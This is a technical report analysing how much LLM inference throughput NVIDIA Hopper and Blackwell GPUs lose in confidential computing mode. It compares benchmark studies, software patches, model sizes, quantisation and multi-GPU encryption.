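### Restoring the overlap

The main patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread, which can run alongside the rest of the program. The worker thread still has to wait for the copy to finish, but the scheduler can launch the next step in the meantime. In one single-GPU test, Asad and Grunseid report that the patches cut the time per output token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as in normal mode.

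They then tested a patched version of SGLang with Qwen2.5-72B on one B200. With 1,024-token prompts, 256-token answers and between 1 and 32 requests at once, the loss was between −0.2% and 0.6%, which is within the noise. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length at 32 requests, the median loss was 1.2%, and the worst was 6.5%, with 4,096-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. They think the loss is larger with longer texts because more data passes between the CPU and the GPU at each step. They give no unpatched result for this model, so we can't tell how much the patches recovered.

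Two smaller patches deal with other side effects of confidential mode:

- **Kernel selection:** FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, times several versions of a kernel and picks the fastest. Confidential mode makes the usual timers unreliable, so FlashInfer may pick a slow one. NVIDIA describes a fix that uses a different clock on the GPU.
- **Pinned memory:** Programs often lock part of the CPU's memory in place so that the GPU can read it directly. The GPU can't do that in confidential mode, so the patched software skips this step.

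NVIDIA also lists CUDA graphs for prefill among its improvements. In the Nemotron test, they cut the wait for the first token at 16 requests from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds in normal mode and from 1,114 to 380 in confidential mode. Because they help both modes about equally, they don't reduce confidential mode's overhead.

vLLM users can switch off async scheduling with the option `--no-async-scheduling`. For Qwen3.6-27B, this recovered 57% of the throughput that confidential mode had cost. The 1.2% loss in the table above compares two synchronous runs, but an operator without confidential mode would leave async scheduling on. Compared with that faster setting, the confidential system still loses 9%.

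Yin and Wang also wrote a worker-thread patch of about 30 lines for vLLM. With 512 requests at once on a B300, it raised throughput in confidential mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 in normal mode. By these figures, the patch closed about half of the gap, although they write that it closed up to 92%. The patched system reached 92% of normal throughput. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat the test, but a version of the patch for the H200 raised throughput by 6 to 7%.

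In June 2026 these patches were not yet standard. Asad and Grunseid wrote that the released inference programs generally lacked the worker thread, and that developers were starting to propose similar changes. NVIDIA ran its benchmark on SGLang 0.5.12 with two additional patches, one for SGLang and one for FlashInfer. Verma and Drean found worker threads in NVIDIA's inference program, TensorRT-LLM, and in NVIDIA's adapted version of SGLang, but not in vLLM. Tinfoil had begun patching vLLM and had cut the overhead for one model by 40% in some experiments.

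SGLang has since reached version 1.0, according to its *environment variables* page. It is unclear whether current releases of SGLang and vLLM include the worker thread, so an operator should check before relying on the low figures.

### Other results on one Blackwell GPU

Verma and Drean and Yin and Wang also tested several models in vLLM on a single B300, without the patches:

| Model | Workload | Normal mode (tokens/s) | Confidential mode (tokens/s) | Loss |
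|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests at once; 128-token prompts and answers | 569 | 444 | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 requests at once; 8,192-token prompts, 512-token answers | 272 | 242 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 128 requests at once | 2,357 | 2,022 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Decode, average over the whole run | 3,302 | 2,873 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Decode | 5,282 | 3,981 | 24.6% |
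| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Decode | 5,583 | 4,040 | 27.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.19 new requests per second | 1,193 | 1,180 | 1.1% |

The first two rows are from Tinfoil and the rest from Phala. Both companies generally ran each test once per mode, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much.

Qwen3.6-27B lost 13% here but 26% in the profiling test, mainly because the lower figure includes the start of the run. For a server that is busy all day, the steady-state figure of 26% is more useful. The 1.1% for GPT-OSS-120B is a poor measure of a server's capacity, because requests arrived so slowly that the GPU could keep up even if each step took longer.

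The two models with the largest losses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, use only 3 or 4 billion of their weights for each token, so the GPU finishes its part of the step quickly. A faster GPU has a similar effect. In another comparison by Yin and Wang, the same workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though the B300 needed a newer version of vLLM.

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference, increases the overhead. The system predicts several tokens ahead and the model then checks them together, which adds exchanges between the CPU and the GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%.

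### Power, memory and monitoring

Confidential mode can increase the energy needed for each token, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that it doesn't affect energy use. It didn't raise the GPU's power draw in their tests. With 64 requests, the GPU drew 687 watts running Qwen3-8B in normal mode and 543 in confidential mode, because it was idle more often. But it also produced 39% fewer tokens, so each token took about 29% more energy. Nemotron, which lost little throughput, used about the same energy per token in both modes.

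Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of the B200's memory for the driver, less than half a per cent of the 183 gigabytes available. The amount doesn't grow with the workload. This reservation leaves slightly less room for the KV cache, which matters only if an operator planned to use nearly all the memory.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to find out why a system is slow. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, can't trace GPU work in this mode, and CUDA's event timers, which programs use to time that work, are restricted and can return negative durations. Engineers can still profile the CPU, trace calls to the driver and measure total throughput. To time individual submissions, Asad and Grunseid had to switch on the GPU's debug mode, which slowed the system, so they measured throughput in separate runs. Debug mode also isn't an option on a machine that holds patient records, because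 a careful verifier rejects any GPU with debugging switched on.

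## How much throughput do single Hopper GPUs lose in tests?

In published tests on a single H100 or H200, throughput losses range from about 4% to nearly 40%, even for models of similar size. Some of the spread arises because the studies calculate the percentage with different denominators. The rest probably comes mostly from differences in software and model format. This explanation is largely inferred, because few of the studies measured where the time went.

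### Loss compared with what?

Suppose a server produces 100 tokens per second in normal mode and 80 in confidential mode. As in the previous section, throughput overhead is the loss as a share of normal throughput, which is 20% here. To get back to 100 tokens per second, an operator would need 25% more hardware, because the missing 20 tokens are 25% of confidential throughput.

Dividing the throughput gap by the confidential figure instead of the non-confidential one makes little difference for small losses, but it turns a 40% loss into 67%. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), for example, reports 45 to 70% higher throughput without confidential mode, which is a loss of 31 to 41%. That test also kept swapping models in and out of the GPU, so its results don't describe steady inference.

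Studies also use different baselines. If a study compares a confidential VM with a server that runs no VM, the measured loss includes the ordinary overhead of virtualisation. Chrapek and colleagues put that overhead at 1.8 to 5.4% for inference on a CPU.

### Llama 2 on rented H100s

For their GPU test, Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich rented two types of Azure machine, one confidential and one not. Both had an H100 NVL, a version of the H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory, and 40 virtual cores of an AMD EPYC processor. The group ran Llama 2 7B in vLLM 0.8.5 and varied the batch size and prompt length.

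The loss fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. The group attributes this to a roughly fixed delay per step from kernel launches and transfers, as on Blackwell, but didn't profile the GPU. They timed the model layer by layer on a CPU, where memory encryption was a major source of overhead. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so those timings can't explain the GPU result.

### Two load tests from Mozilla

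Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger losses in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work at Anonym, a part of Mozilla, and used a Google Cloud machine type with one 80-gigabyte H100, 26 virtual cores and Intel TDX. They tested Mistral-7B, which uses all of its 7 billion weights for every token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token.

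In their closed-loop test, the number of open requests stays constant, because the test program sends a new request whenever one finishes. Each figure is an average of three trials:

| Model | Open requests | Normal mode (requests/s) | Confidential mode (requests/s) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 11.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 1.37 | 1.18 | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 1.42 | 1.26 | 11.3% |
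| Mistral-7B | 80 | 1.52 | 1.28 | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 1.54 | 1.32 | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 16.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 16.8% |

The paper gives these losses as 11.5 to 20.2%, because it divides by the confidential figure.

Qwen3-30B-A3B's throughput stopped rising at 32 open requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 in normal mode. An operator who tested only with 24 open requests would expect a 10% loss but see 17% under heavier load.

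In the fixed-rate test, requests arrive at a set pace whether or not the server keeps up. Wang and colleagues sent 10 requests per second to Mistral-7B and 5 to Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Average | Mistral-7B, normal | Mistral-7B, confidential | Qwen3-30B-A3B, normal | Qwen3-30B-A3B, confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens per second | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |
| Tokens per second for each request | 28.5 | 25.2 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
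| Time to first token (s) | 280 | 341 | 395 | 504 |
| Time to complete answer (s) | 315 | 381 | 415 | 527 |

Total throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper's own figures are 17.7% and 21.1%.

### Five minutes to the first token

The other numbers support the 280-second wait for the first token, though it looks like a mistake in the units next to the waits of 1 to 24 seconds in the closed-loop test. In normal mode, a Mistral-7B answer took 35 seconds from its first token to its last, at 28.5 tokens per second, so it was about 1,000 tokens long. The same calculation gives about 1,000 tokens in the other three columns. At that length, the total of 1,459 tokens per second is about 1.5 answers per second, close to the server's maximum of 1.54 in the closed-loop test.

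So 10 requests arrived every second and the server finished one and a half. Nearly all of the 280 seconds must have been time in a queue, where the wait grows with each new arrival:

wait of the *n*th request ≈ *n* × (1 / requests finished per second − 1 / requests arriving per second)

With the measured throughputs and 1,000 tokens per answer, this formula predicts that confidential mode lengthens the average wait by 21% for Mistral-7B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wang and colleagues measured 21.8% and 27.8%. Almost all of the increase results from the throughput loss already measured, though they interpret it as a latency penalty to which the larger model is more sensitive. These figures are of little use for estimating the wait on a server that can keep up with incoming requests.

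In the closed-loop test with 32 open requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's median time to first token was 2.9 seconds in normal mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, a difference of more than 600%. With 40 requests, the gap was only about 10%, at 20.2 and 22.2 seconds. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gap to saturation and don't treat it as a typical overhead. Their figures fit that explanation, because an answer took about 20 seconds to generate, and a median wait that long suggests that most new requests had to wait for an earlier one to finish. At 32 requests, this had happened only in confidential mode.

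With Mistral-7B, the first token instead came 19% sooner in confidential mode at 32 open requests and 23% sooner at 48, although throughput was lower. One possible reason, which nobody measured, is that a slower server finishes fewer answers, so the test program sends fewer new prompts to compete for prefill.

### A much larger loss on an H200

Schambach and colleagues, whose attestation system was described earlier, also measured inference with Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 with Intel TDX, using prompts and answers of 128 tokens and batches of 1 to 64. They report a throughput overhead of 35.0 to 62.8% and a rise of 35.2 to 73.9% in the time between tokens. Both overheads tended to shrink as the batch grew. In a separate test with one request at a time, the wait for the first token rose by 11.2 to 38.3%, with smaller increases for longer prompts.

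The throughput figures are probably also relative to confidential mode. If throughput had fallen by 62.8% from normal, each token would have taken 2.7 times as long, an increase of about 170%, but the measured increase never exceeded 74%. Dividing the drop by confidential-mode throughput instead makes the throughput and per-token time ranges roughly agree. The loss relative to normal throughput is then 26 to 39%.

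That loss is still several times larger than others found. Verma and Drean report a loss of 8% for the same model on a single H200, also with TDX, so neither the GPU nor the type of confidential VM can fully explain the difference. The attestation software can't fully explain it either, because Schambach and colleagues found no measurable difference between confidential VMs with and without it.

The inference program is a more likely cause. The paper cites version 0.17 of TensorRT-LLM, which probably lacked at least some of the NVIDIA optimisations for confidential mode that Verma and Drean found in a release candidate of version 1.3.

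The model's format may also matter. Schambach and colleagues cite a version of Llama-3.1-8B that stores each weight in one byte instead of the usual two, so the weights take up about 8 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second from its memory, so it could read them in about 1.7 milliseconds. If a step took only that long, a 74% increase would add just 1.3 milliseconds. Real steps take longer, but on a small model in a compact format, even a very short delay is still a large percentage of the step time.

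The loss may also be inflated because the Intel system was a pre-production model. The paper calls its baseline "native" inference, and if that means inference without a VM, the loss includes the overhead of virtualisation.

### What the profiling found

*Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* (Yang, Sonji and Jog, University of Virginia, 2025) provides the best evidence on what causes the slowdown. It profiled an H100 NVL with Intel TDX across a set of general GPU programs. Kernels ran only 0.48% longer in confidential mode, but launching one took 1.42 times as long on average, and the wait between launch and execution was 2.3 times as long.

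Yang and colleagues traced what the CPU does during a launch. In confidential mode, the driver allocated a staging buffer and converted private memory to shared memory, which required calls to the TDX module and the hypervisor. They attribute most of the extra launch time to these calls. This work may be part of the unexplained setup that Verma and Drean noticed before encryption, though the trace covers a single launch on one Hopper system.

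The Virginia group also ran Llama-3-8B in vLLM. They published throughput relative to another inference program, from which the loss follows:

| Batch size | Loss with 16-bit weights | Loss with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 12% | 11 to 14% |
| 8 | −2 to −4% | 9 to 13% |
| 64 | 3 to 7% | 4 to 5% |

The ranges cover sequence lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens. The published ratios have only one decimal place, so each loss could be off by a percentage point or more, and the error could be larger at large batches. With 16-bit weights and a batch of 8, confidential mode was faster, which is more likely to be a measurement problem than a real gain. The GPU was in debug mode and the CPU ran at a fixed 2.1 gigahertz, which may both have affected the loss.

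### Why the studies disagree

The throughput loss shrank with larger batches in the ETH Zurich, Virginia and H200 tests. It didn't shrink with more open requests in the Mozilla test, but the number of open requests isn't the batch size, because extra requests only lengthen the queue once the server is full. Small batches therefore can't easily explain why Mozilla's losses were two to three times those at ETH Zurich.

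The CPU could contribute to the difference, since ETH Zurich used AMD processors and the other groups used Intel's. But Llama-3-8B lost only 3 to 7% of its throughput on Intel at a batch size of 64, so Intel TDX alone isn't enough to cause a large loss. No group ran the same GPU test on both AMD and Intel processors.

Software could easily account for Mozilla's result, but Wang and colleagues don't name their inference program or say whether it used CUDA graphs. Running without graphs could by itself cause a loss of that size. Scheduling may matter just as much, since vLLM's overlap between steps caused much of its loss on Blackwell. ETH Zurich's figures may be low because vLLM 0.8.5 overlapped steps less than later versions do and so had less to lose, but this is a guess.

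The results are also uncertain because the ETH Zurich and Mozilla groups rented their machines, so the two modes may have run on different physical servers. Leftover GPU state from earlier jobs distorted an early run by Asad and Grunseid. The same problem could produce an error about as large as Mozilla's losses, though nothing indicates that it did.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what caused the loss, because they didn't record transfer times, GPU utilisation or kernel timings. They cite an earlier Hopper benchmark by Zhu and colleagues (2024) that pointed to transfers between CPU and GPU. Schambach and colleagues also attribute the loss to these transfers, but they didn't time them separately.

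### The results on one definition

The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput. Funding matters less here than for Blackwell, where companies that sell confidential computing ran the main tests. The largest losses in the table even come from a system that Supermicro (2026) markets jointly with the software company Scontain, on the server model that Schambach and colleagues cite.

| Study | GPU and CPU protection | Model | Load | Throughput overhead | Who paid |
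|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 NVL, AMD SEV-SNP | Llama 2 7B | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4.4 to 7.5% | A Swiss public research programme, with support and hardware from Intel |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 32 to 100 open requests | 11.3 to 15.8% | Apparently Mozilla, the authors' employer |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 10 new requests per second | 15.0% | As above |
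| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24 to 50 open requests | 10.3 to 16.8% | As above |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 new requests per second | 17.5% | As above |
| Yang and colleagues | H100 NVL, Intel TDX | Llama-3-8B, 16-bit | Batches of 1 and 64 | 10 to 12% and 3 to 7% | University of Virginia |
| Verma and Drean | H200, Intel TDX | Llama-3.1-8B | Not given | 8% | Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference |
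| Schambach and colleagues | H200, Intel TDX | Llama-3.1-8B | Batches of 1 to 64 | Probably 26 to 39% | Probably Scontain and Supermicro |

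## Why does the overhead shrink as models grow, and when does it not?

Confidential mode adds a nearly fixed amount of time to each decode step. Larger models usually have longer steps, so the added time is a smaller share of each step and reduces throughput less. The overhead does not shrink this way when a large model has short steps, as some mixture-of-experts and compressed models do, or when the added time grows with the step.

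If a step takes time *T* in normal mode and confidential mode adds time *a*, the machine goes from 1/*T* steps per second to 1/(*T* + *a*), so:

throughput overhead = *a* / (*T* + *a*)

If confidential mode adds 0.5 milliseconds, a model with 5-millisecond steps loses 9% of its throughput and a model with 50-millisecond steps loses 1%.

### The benchmark behind the claim

The usual evidence is a benchmark by Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. Phala, the company behind some of the B300 tests described earlier, led the work, and io.net and the IOG Foundation paid for it. The group ran three models in vLLM 0.5.4, using prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations, on two machines: an H100 NVL with an AMD processor and SEV-SNP, and an H200 NVL with an Intel processor and TDX. They compressed the 70-billion-weight model to 4 bits per weight to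 fit it on one GPU.

| GPU | Model | Normal mode, one request (tokens/s) | Confidential mode, one request (tokens/s) | Loss, one request | Loss at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 132.4 | 123.3 | 6.85% | 3.2% |
| H100 | Phi-3-14B | 69.8 | 66.6 | 4.58% | 2.3% |
| H100 | Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit | 2.48 | 2.48 | −0.13% | −0.4% |
| H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 132.8 | 121.0 | 8.84% | 7.6% |
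| H200 | Phi-3-14B | 73.0 | 68.4 | 6.24% | 7.4% |
| H200 | Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit | 4.18 | 4.08 | 2.29% | 0.6% |

With one request at a time, the loss shrank on both GPUs as models got larger. But at full load on the H200, the loss was almost as large for the 14B model as for the 8B model.

The wait for the first token also fits the claim less well. On the H100, it rose by 19% for the 8B model and 18% for the 14B model. On the H200, it rose more for the 14B model (26%) than for the 8B model (21%). For the 70B model, it rose by only about 4% on the H200 and not at all on the H100. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increases to data transfers between CPU and GPU but didn't profile them. Another possible cause is that vLLM launched the prefill kernels one by one, without a CUDA graph.

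Text length had little effect on the overhead, although the group concludes that longer texts reduce it. For the 8B model on the H100, the loss was 7.16% for texts of up to 100 tokens and 6.65% for texts of 501 to 1,500. For the 14B model on the H200, the loss rose from 5.74% to 6.35%.

### About 17 microseconds per layer

With one request at a time, the step time is simply one second divided by the tokens per second. Zhu and colleagues don't publish the times below, but they follow from the throughput figures and the number of layers in each model:

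| GPU | Model | Layers | Normal step (ms) | Added time (ms) | Added time per layer (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 7.56 | 0.555 | 17.4 |
| H100 | Phi-3-14B | 40 | 14.33 | 0.687 | 17.2 |
| H200 | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 7.53 | 0.731 | 22.8 |
| H200 | Phi-3-14B | 40 | 13.70 | 0.912 | 22.8 |

The added time isn't quite fixed. Both it and the number of layers grew by about a quarter from the 8B model to the 14B model.

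Kernel launches are the obvious explanation, because every layer needs roughly the same number of them. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) counted launches on an H100 without confidential mode or CUDA graphs. Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, needed 848 launches per decode step, or 53 per layer. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, needed 1,537, or about 55 per layer.

Two models are weak evidence, though. Phi-3-14B is also a quarter wider than Llama-3.1-8B (width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model), so a delay that grows with width would fit the data equally well. But there is no obvious reason for such a delay.

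It is also odd that depth matters at all if vLLM starts the decode step with a CUDA graph. The software's age may be the reason. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) found that under CUDA 11.8, the time to launch a graph grew in proportion to the number of kernels in it. Under CUDA 13.0, it rose only from 1.9 microseconds for one kernel to 5.9 for 2,000. Zhu and colleagues used CUDA 12.5, so the driver may still have had to encrypt more commands for a deeper model. If that's right, the added time should depend less on depth with current software. This fits the Blackwell tests, in which confidential mode without overlap between steps added about 0.36 milliseconds per token to both Nemotron-120B and Qwen3.6-27B.

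The H200's normal steps were hardly shorter than the H100's, so its larger losses came from more added time. The two machines also had different CPUs, so the test can't separate the GPU's effect from the CPU's. The CPU could well matter, since Vellaisamy and colleagues found that a machine with a faster CPU spent 10 to 29% less time preparing and launching kernels.

### Why the GPU's work grows faster

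A layer consists mostly of matrices, and both sides of each matrix grow with the model's width. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the weights in each layer, but the number of launches stays about the same:

added time ∝ depth

GPU time ∝ depth × width²

The timings fit this well. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096 and Phi-3-14B a width of 5,120, so Phi's layers should take 1.56 times as long as Llama's. In normal mode on the H100, Phi's layers took 358 microseconds each and Llama's took 236, a ratio of 1.52.

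Doubling the number of layers without making them wider doubles both the GPU's work and the added time, so the percentage loss stays the same. Large models lose less because they tend to be wider as well as deeper. With newer software, the added time may no longer depend on depth, in which case extra layers should also reduce the percentage loss.

### What would a 70B model lose at a normal speed?

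The near-zero loss for Llama-3.1-70B is the benchmark's most quoted result, but it is also the least useful. The model produced 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 403 milliseconds. Its 4-bit weights take up about 35 gigabytes, which this GPU can read in 9 milliseconds. Generating each token therefore took about 45 times as long as reading the weights, probably because the software that unpacked them was slow. Even if confidential mode had added 4 milliseconds per token, seven times as much as for the 8B model, the loss would have been only 1%.

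We can roughly estimate the overhead for a properly working 70B model by assuming that each of its 80 layers adds 17 microseconds, or 1.4 milliseconds in total. We also assume that a step takes twice as long as reading the weights, which is about what the two smaller models achieved on the H100.

| Format of the weights | Size (GB) | Time to read them (ms) | Assumed step (ms) | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
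| 16-bit | 140 | 36 | 72 | 1.9% |
| 8-bit | 70 | 18 | 36 | 3.7% |
| 4-bit | 35 | 9 | 18 | 7.2% |

The 16-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B wouldn't fit on this GPU, so that row is only for comparison. At 16 bits the claim holds, as the 70B model's loss is less than a third of the 8B model's 6.85%. At 4 bits the advantage disappears. The 70B model is twice as wide as the 8B model, so each layer has about four times as many weights, but each weight takes up a quarter of the space. The GPU therefore reads about the same number of bytes per layer for both.

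The figure of 23 microseconds per layer may be too low for this model. On the H200, the measured loss of 2.29% corresponds to 5.6 milliseconds per step, three times what the model's 80 layers would add at that rate. The extra time may come from additional kernels needed to unpack the weights.

Better software greatly lowers the estimate. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen2.5-72B, also with 4-bit weights, on a B200 with patched SGLang, and it lost at most 0.6% in their main test. The patches had nearly eliminated the added time, so short steps no longer mattered much. Minions Secure, the Stanford prototype, likewise added less than 1% to the latency of a 32B model on an H100.

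### Batch size and context length

Adding GPU work per step without adding CPU work has the same effect as using a larger model. Batch size is the clearest example. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran GPT-2, a small older model, on an H200 without confidential mode. Increasing the batch from one request to 16 raised the GPU's working time from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds, while the CPU's time for preparing and launching kernels rose only from 5.0 to 5.5 milliseconds.

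The Nemotron-120B test by Asad and Grunseid shows the effect in confidential mode. The formula, applied to their time per token, comes close to the measured losses:

| Requests at once | Normal time per token (ms) | Added time (ms) | Loss from the formula | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.36 | 0.33 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 15.88 | 0.35 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 64 | 21.81 | 0.36 | 1.6% | 1.7% |

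An operator can also use the formula to find how long a normal step must take to keep the loss within a chosen limit. If the added time is 0.36 milliseconds, keeping the loss below 2% requires normal steps of at least 18 milliseconds. Step time is a better guide to the loss than the number of weights, and anyone can measure it without a confidential machine.

Longer contexts reduce the overhead by enlarging the KV cache, which the GPU reads at every step along with the weights. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token. A single 1,500-token conversation, the longest that Zhu and colleagues tested, adds only 0.2 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of weights, which explains why they saw so little effect. With 64 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, the cache reaches 34 gigabytes, and the GPU reads three times as much per step as for the weights alone. Tinfoil's test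 of Gemma 4 31B fits this pattern, with a loss of 22% for short texts and 11% for long ones, though the longer prompts also meant more prefill.

Larger batches don't help if the added time grows with them, as it did when unpatched SGLang lost the overlap between steps while running Qwen3-8B. The added time, calculated by dividing the number of requests by the throughput, was about 2.2 milliseconds per step at 16 requests and 3.7 at 64, including prefill.

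NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* contains another exception. It states that confidential mode has more effect on smaller units of work, but some of its results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on B300s show the opposite. With 1,024-token prompts, the loss rose from 2.0% at 4 simultaneous requests to 7.5% at 128, then fell to 4.6% at 256. With 8,192-token prompts, it stayed between 1.0% and 3.6%, with no clear trend. NVIDIA doesn't explain the rise. The model is too large for one B300, so a likely cause is encrypted traffic between GPUs, which increases with batch size.

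### Models that use few of their weights

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of weights, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token. The weights used for a token are its active parameters. They determine how much arithmetic the GPU does per token, so a model with 30 billion weights can have steps almost as short as those of a model with 3 billion.

That comparison only works for small batches. Different requests need different experts, and the GPU has to read every expert that any request in the batch uses. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected number:

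experts read per layer = *n* × (1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*)

Here *n* is the number of experts, *s* is *n* divided by the number active per token, and *b* is the batch size. The formula treats all experts as equally popular. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 per token, so *s* is 16:

| Batch size | Experts read, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 52 |
| 32 | 112 |
| 64 | 126 |

At a batch size of 64, the GPU reads nearly the whole model at every step. Memory traffic then depends more on the model's total size than on its active parameters, so the overhead should fall accordingly, although the amount of arithmetic still depends on the active parameters.

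In Mozilla's H100 test, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 17.5% of its throughput under a fixed stream of requests, while Mistral-7B lost 15.0%. Wang and colleagues caution that size alone may not explain the difference. The two models also received requests at different rates, and the larger model had shorter steps. In normal mode, each request received a token about every 20 milliseconds from Qwen3-30B-A3B and every 35 milliseconds from Mistral-7B.

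Batch size probably contributed. Dividing total throughput by the speed of each request suggests that the server handled about 20 requests at once with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 51 with Mistral-7B. At two bytes per weight, Qwen's weights fill 61 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, which leaves little room for the KV cache and limits how many requests can run at once. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore need as much memory as a large model even though its steps are as short as a small model's.

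Phala's B300 tests give a cleaner comparison because they include two models from the same family. Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token, lost 14% of its throughput, while Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses about 4 billion per token, lost 28%.

Mixture-of-experts models can also need more launches. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 9,305 launches per step for OLMoE-1B/7B, which has about 1 billion active parameters. That is 11 times as many launches as Llama-3.2-1B needed. For Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, another such model, raising the batch size from 1 request to 16 only reduced the GPU's idle time from 81.5% to 73.3%. When the GPU is already waiting for the CPU, slower launches make it wait longer. These tests ran in eager mode, however. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang combine the work of many experts into a few kernels, so the difference should be much smaller in a real service.

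### Compressed weights and faster GPUs

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, so the GPU has less to read and finishes each step sooner. The number of launches stays about the same or increases, so the percentage overhead rises. Llama-3.1-8B on the H200 lost 8.8% of its throughput with 16-bit weights. If 8-bit weights halved the step time and the added time stayed at 0.73 milliseconds, the loss would be 16%. If more efficient software also cut the step to the time needed to read the weights, about 1.7 milliseconds, the loss would be 30%.

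This is evidence that the model's format was one cause of the high losses that Schambach and colleagues measured on an H200. They ran the same model with 8-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache. Their baseline was an ordinary VM, so virtualisation overhead doesn't explain the losses.

In the University of Virginia's H100 test, 4-bit weights clearly raised the overhead only at a batch size of 8. The GPU spends some time unpacking 4-bit weights, so its steps don't become four times shorter.

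Other optimisations have the same side effect. Vellaisamy and colleagues switched Llama-3.2-1B to a faster method of computing attention, which cut one run from 304 to 96 milliseconds. The GPU's working time fell much more than the CPU's, so the CPU's share of their combined working time rose from 4% to 10%. Such improvements are still worthwhile because they make the confidential system faster too, even though its percentage loss is higher.

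Faster GPUs also shorten each step. A B300 reads about 8 terabytes per second from its memory, more than twice as much as an H100, so each step of a model of a given size leaves less time to hide the delay. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode also slows each launch by a larger factor on Blackwell than on Hopper. A model with a negligible throughput loss on an H100 may therefore have a noticeable one on its successor.

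### When the model no longer fits

The trend can also reverse once a model outgrows the memory of a single device. Chrapek and colleagues saw this on CPUs. Running Llama 2 on one processor with TDX reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with a server without VMs. The 70B version needs the memory of two processors, and running it across both raised the overhead to 12 to 24%. They attribute this to the encrypted link between the processors and to software that placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

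An operator can split a model over several GPUs, which then have to exchange data at every step, or keep some of the weights in CPU memory and send them to the GPU when needed. Park, Thans and colleagues (2026) put the throughput overhead of the second method at more than 150% in confidential mode. They presumably divided the lost throughput by the confidential throughput, which would make the loss more than 60% of normal throughput.

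## What does confidential mode cost when a model is spread over several GPUs?

With software adapted to confidential mode, a model spread over four or eight Blackwell GPUs usually loses less than 8% of its throughput, though short answers can raise the loss to about 15%. The GPUs send each other intermediate results, and Blackwell encrypts all of this traffic. Larger batches produce more traffic, so the slowdown from encryption doesn't shrink as batches grow, unlike the slowdown from fixed delays on a single GPU.

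### Dividing a model between GPUs

Tensor parallelism splits each layer over several GPUs. Each GPU multiplies the same input by its own slice of the weights, which gives a partial result. The GPUs then add these results and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. Verma and Drean count two all-reduces per layer, one after attention and one after the rest of the layer. The next calculation can't start until the all-reduce has finished.

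Llama-3.1-70B represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, so one all-reduce handles about 16 kilobytes per token. Each step needs 160 all-reduces, two for each of the model's 80 layers. An all-reduce handles about half a megabyte when 32 requests decode together, and 17 megabytes during prefill of a 1,024-token prompt. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on the fixed delay of each exchange, while prefill speed depends mostly on the bandwidth between the GPUs.

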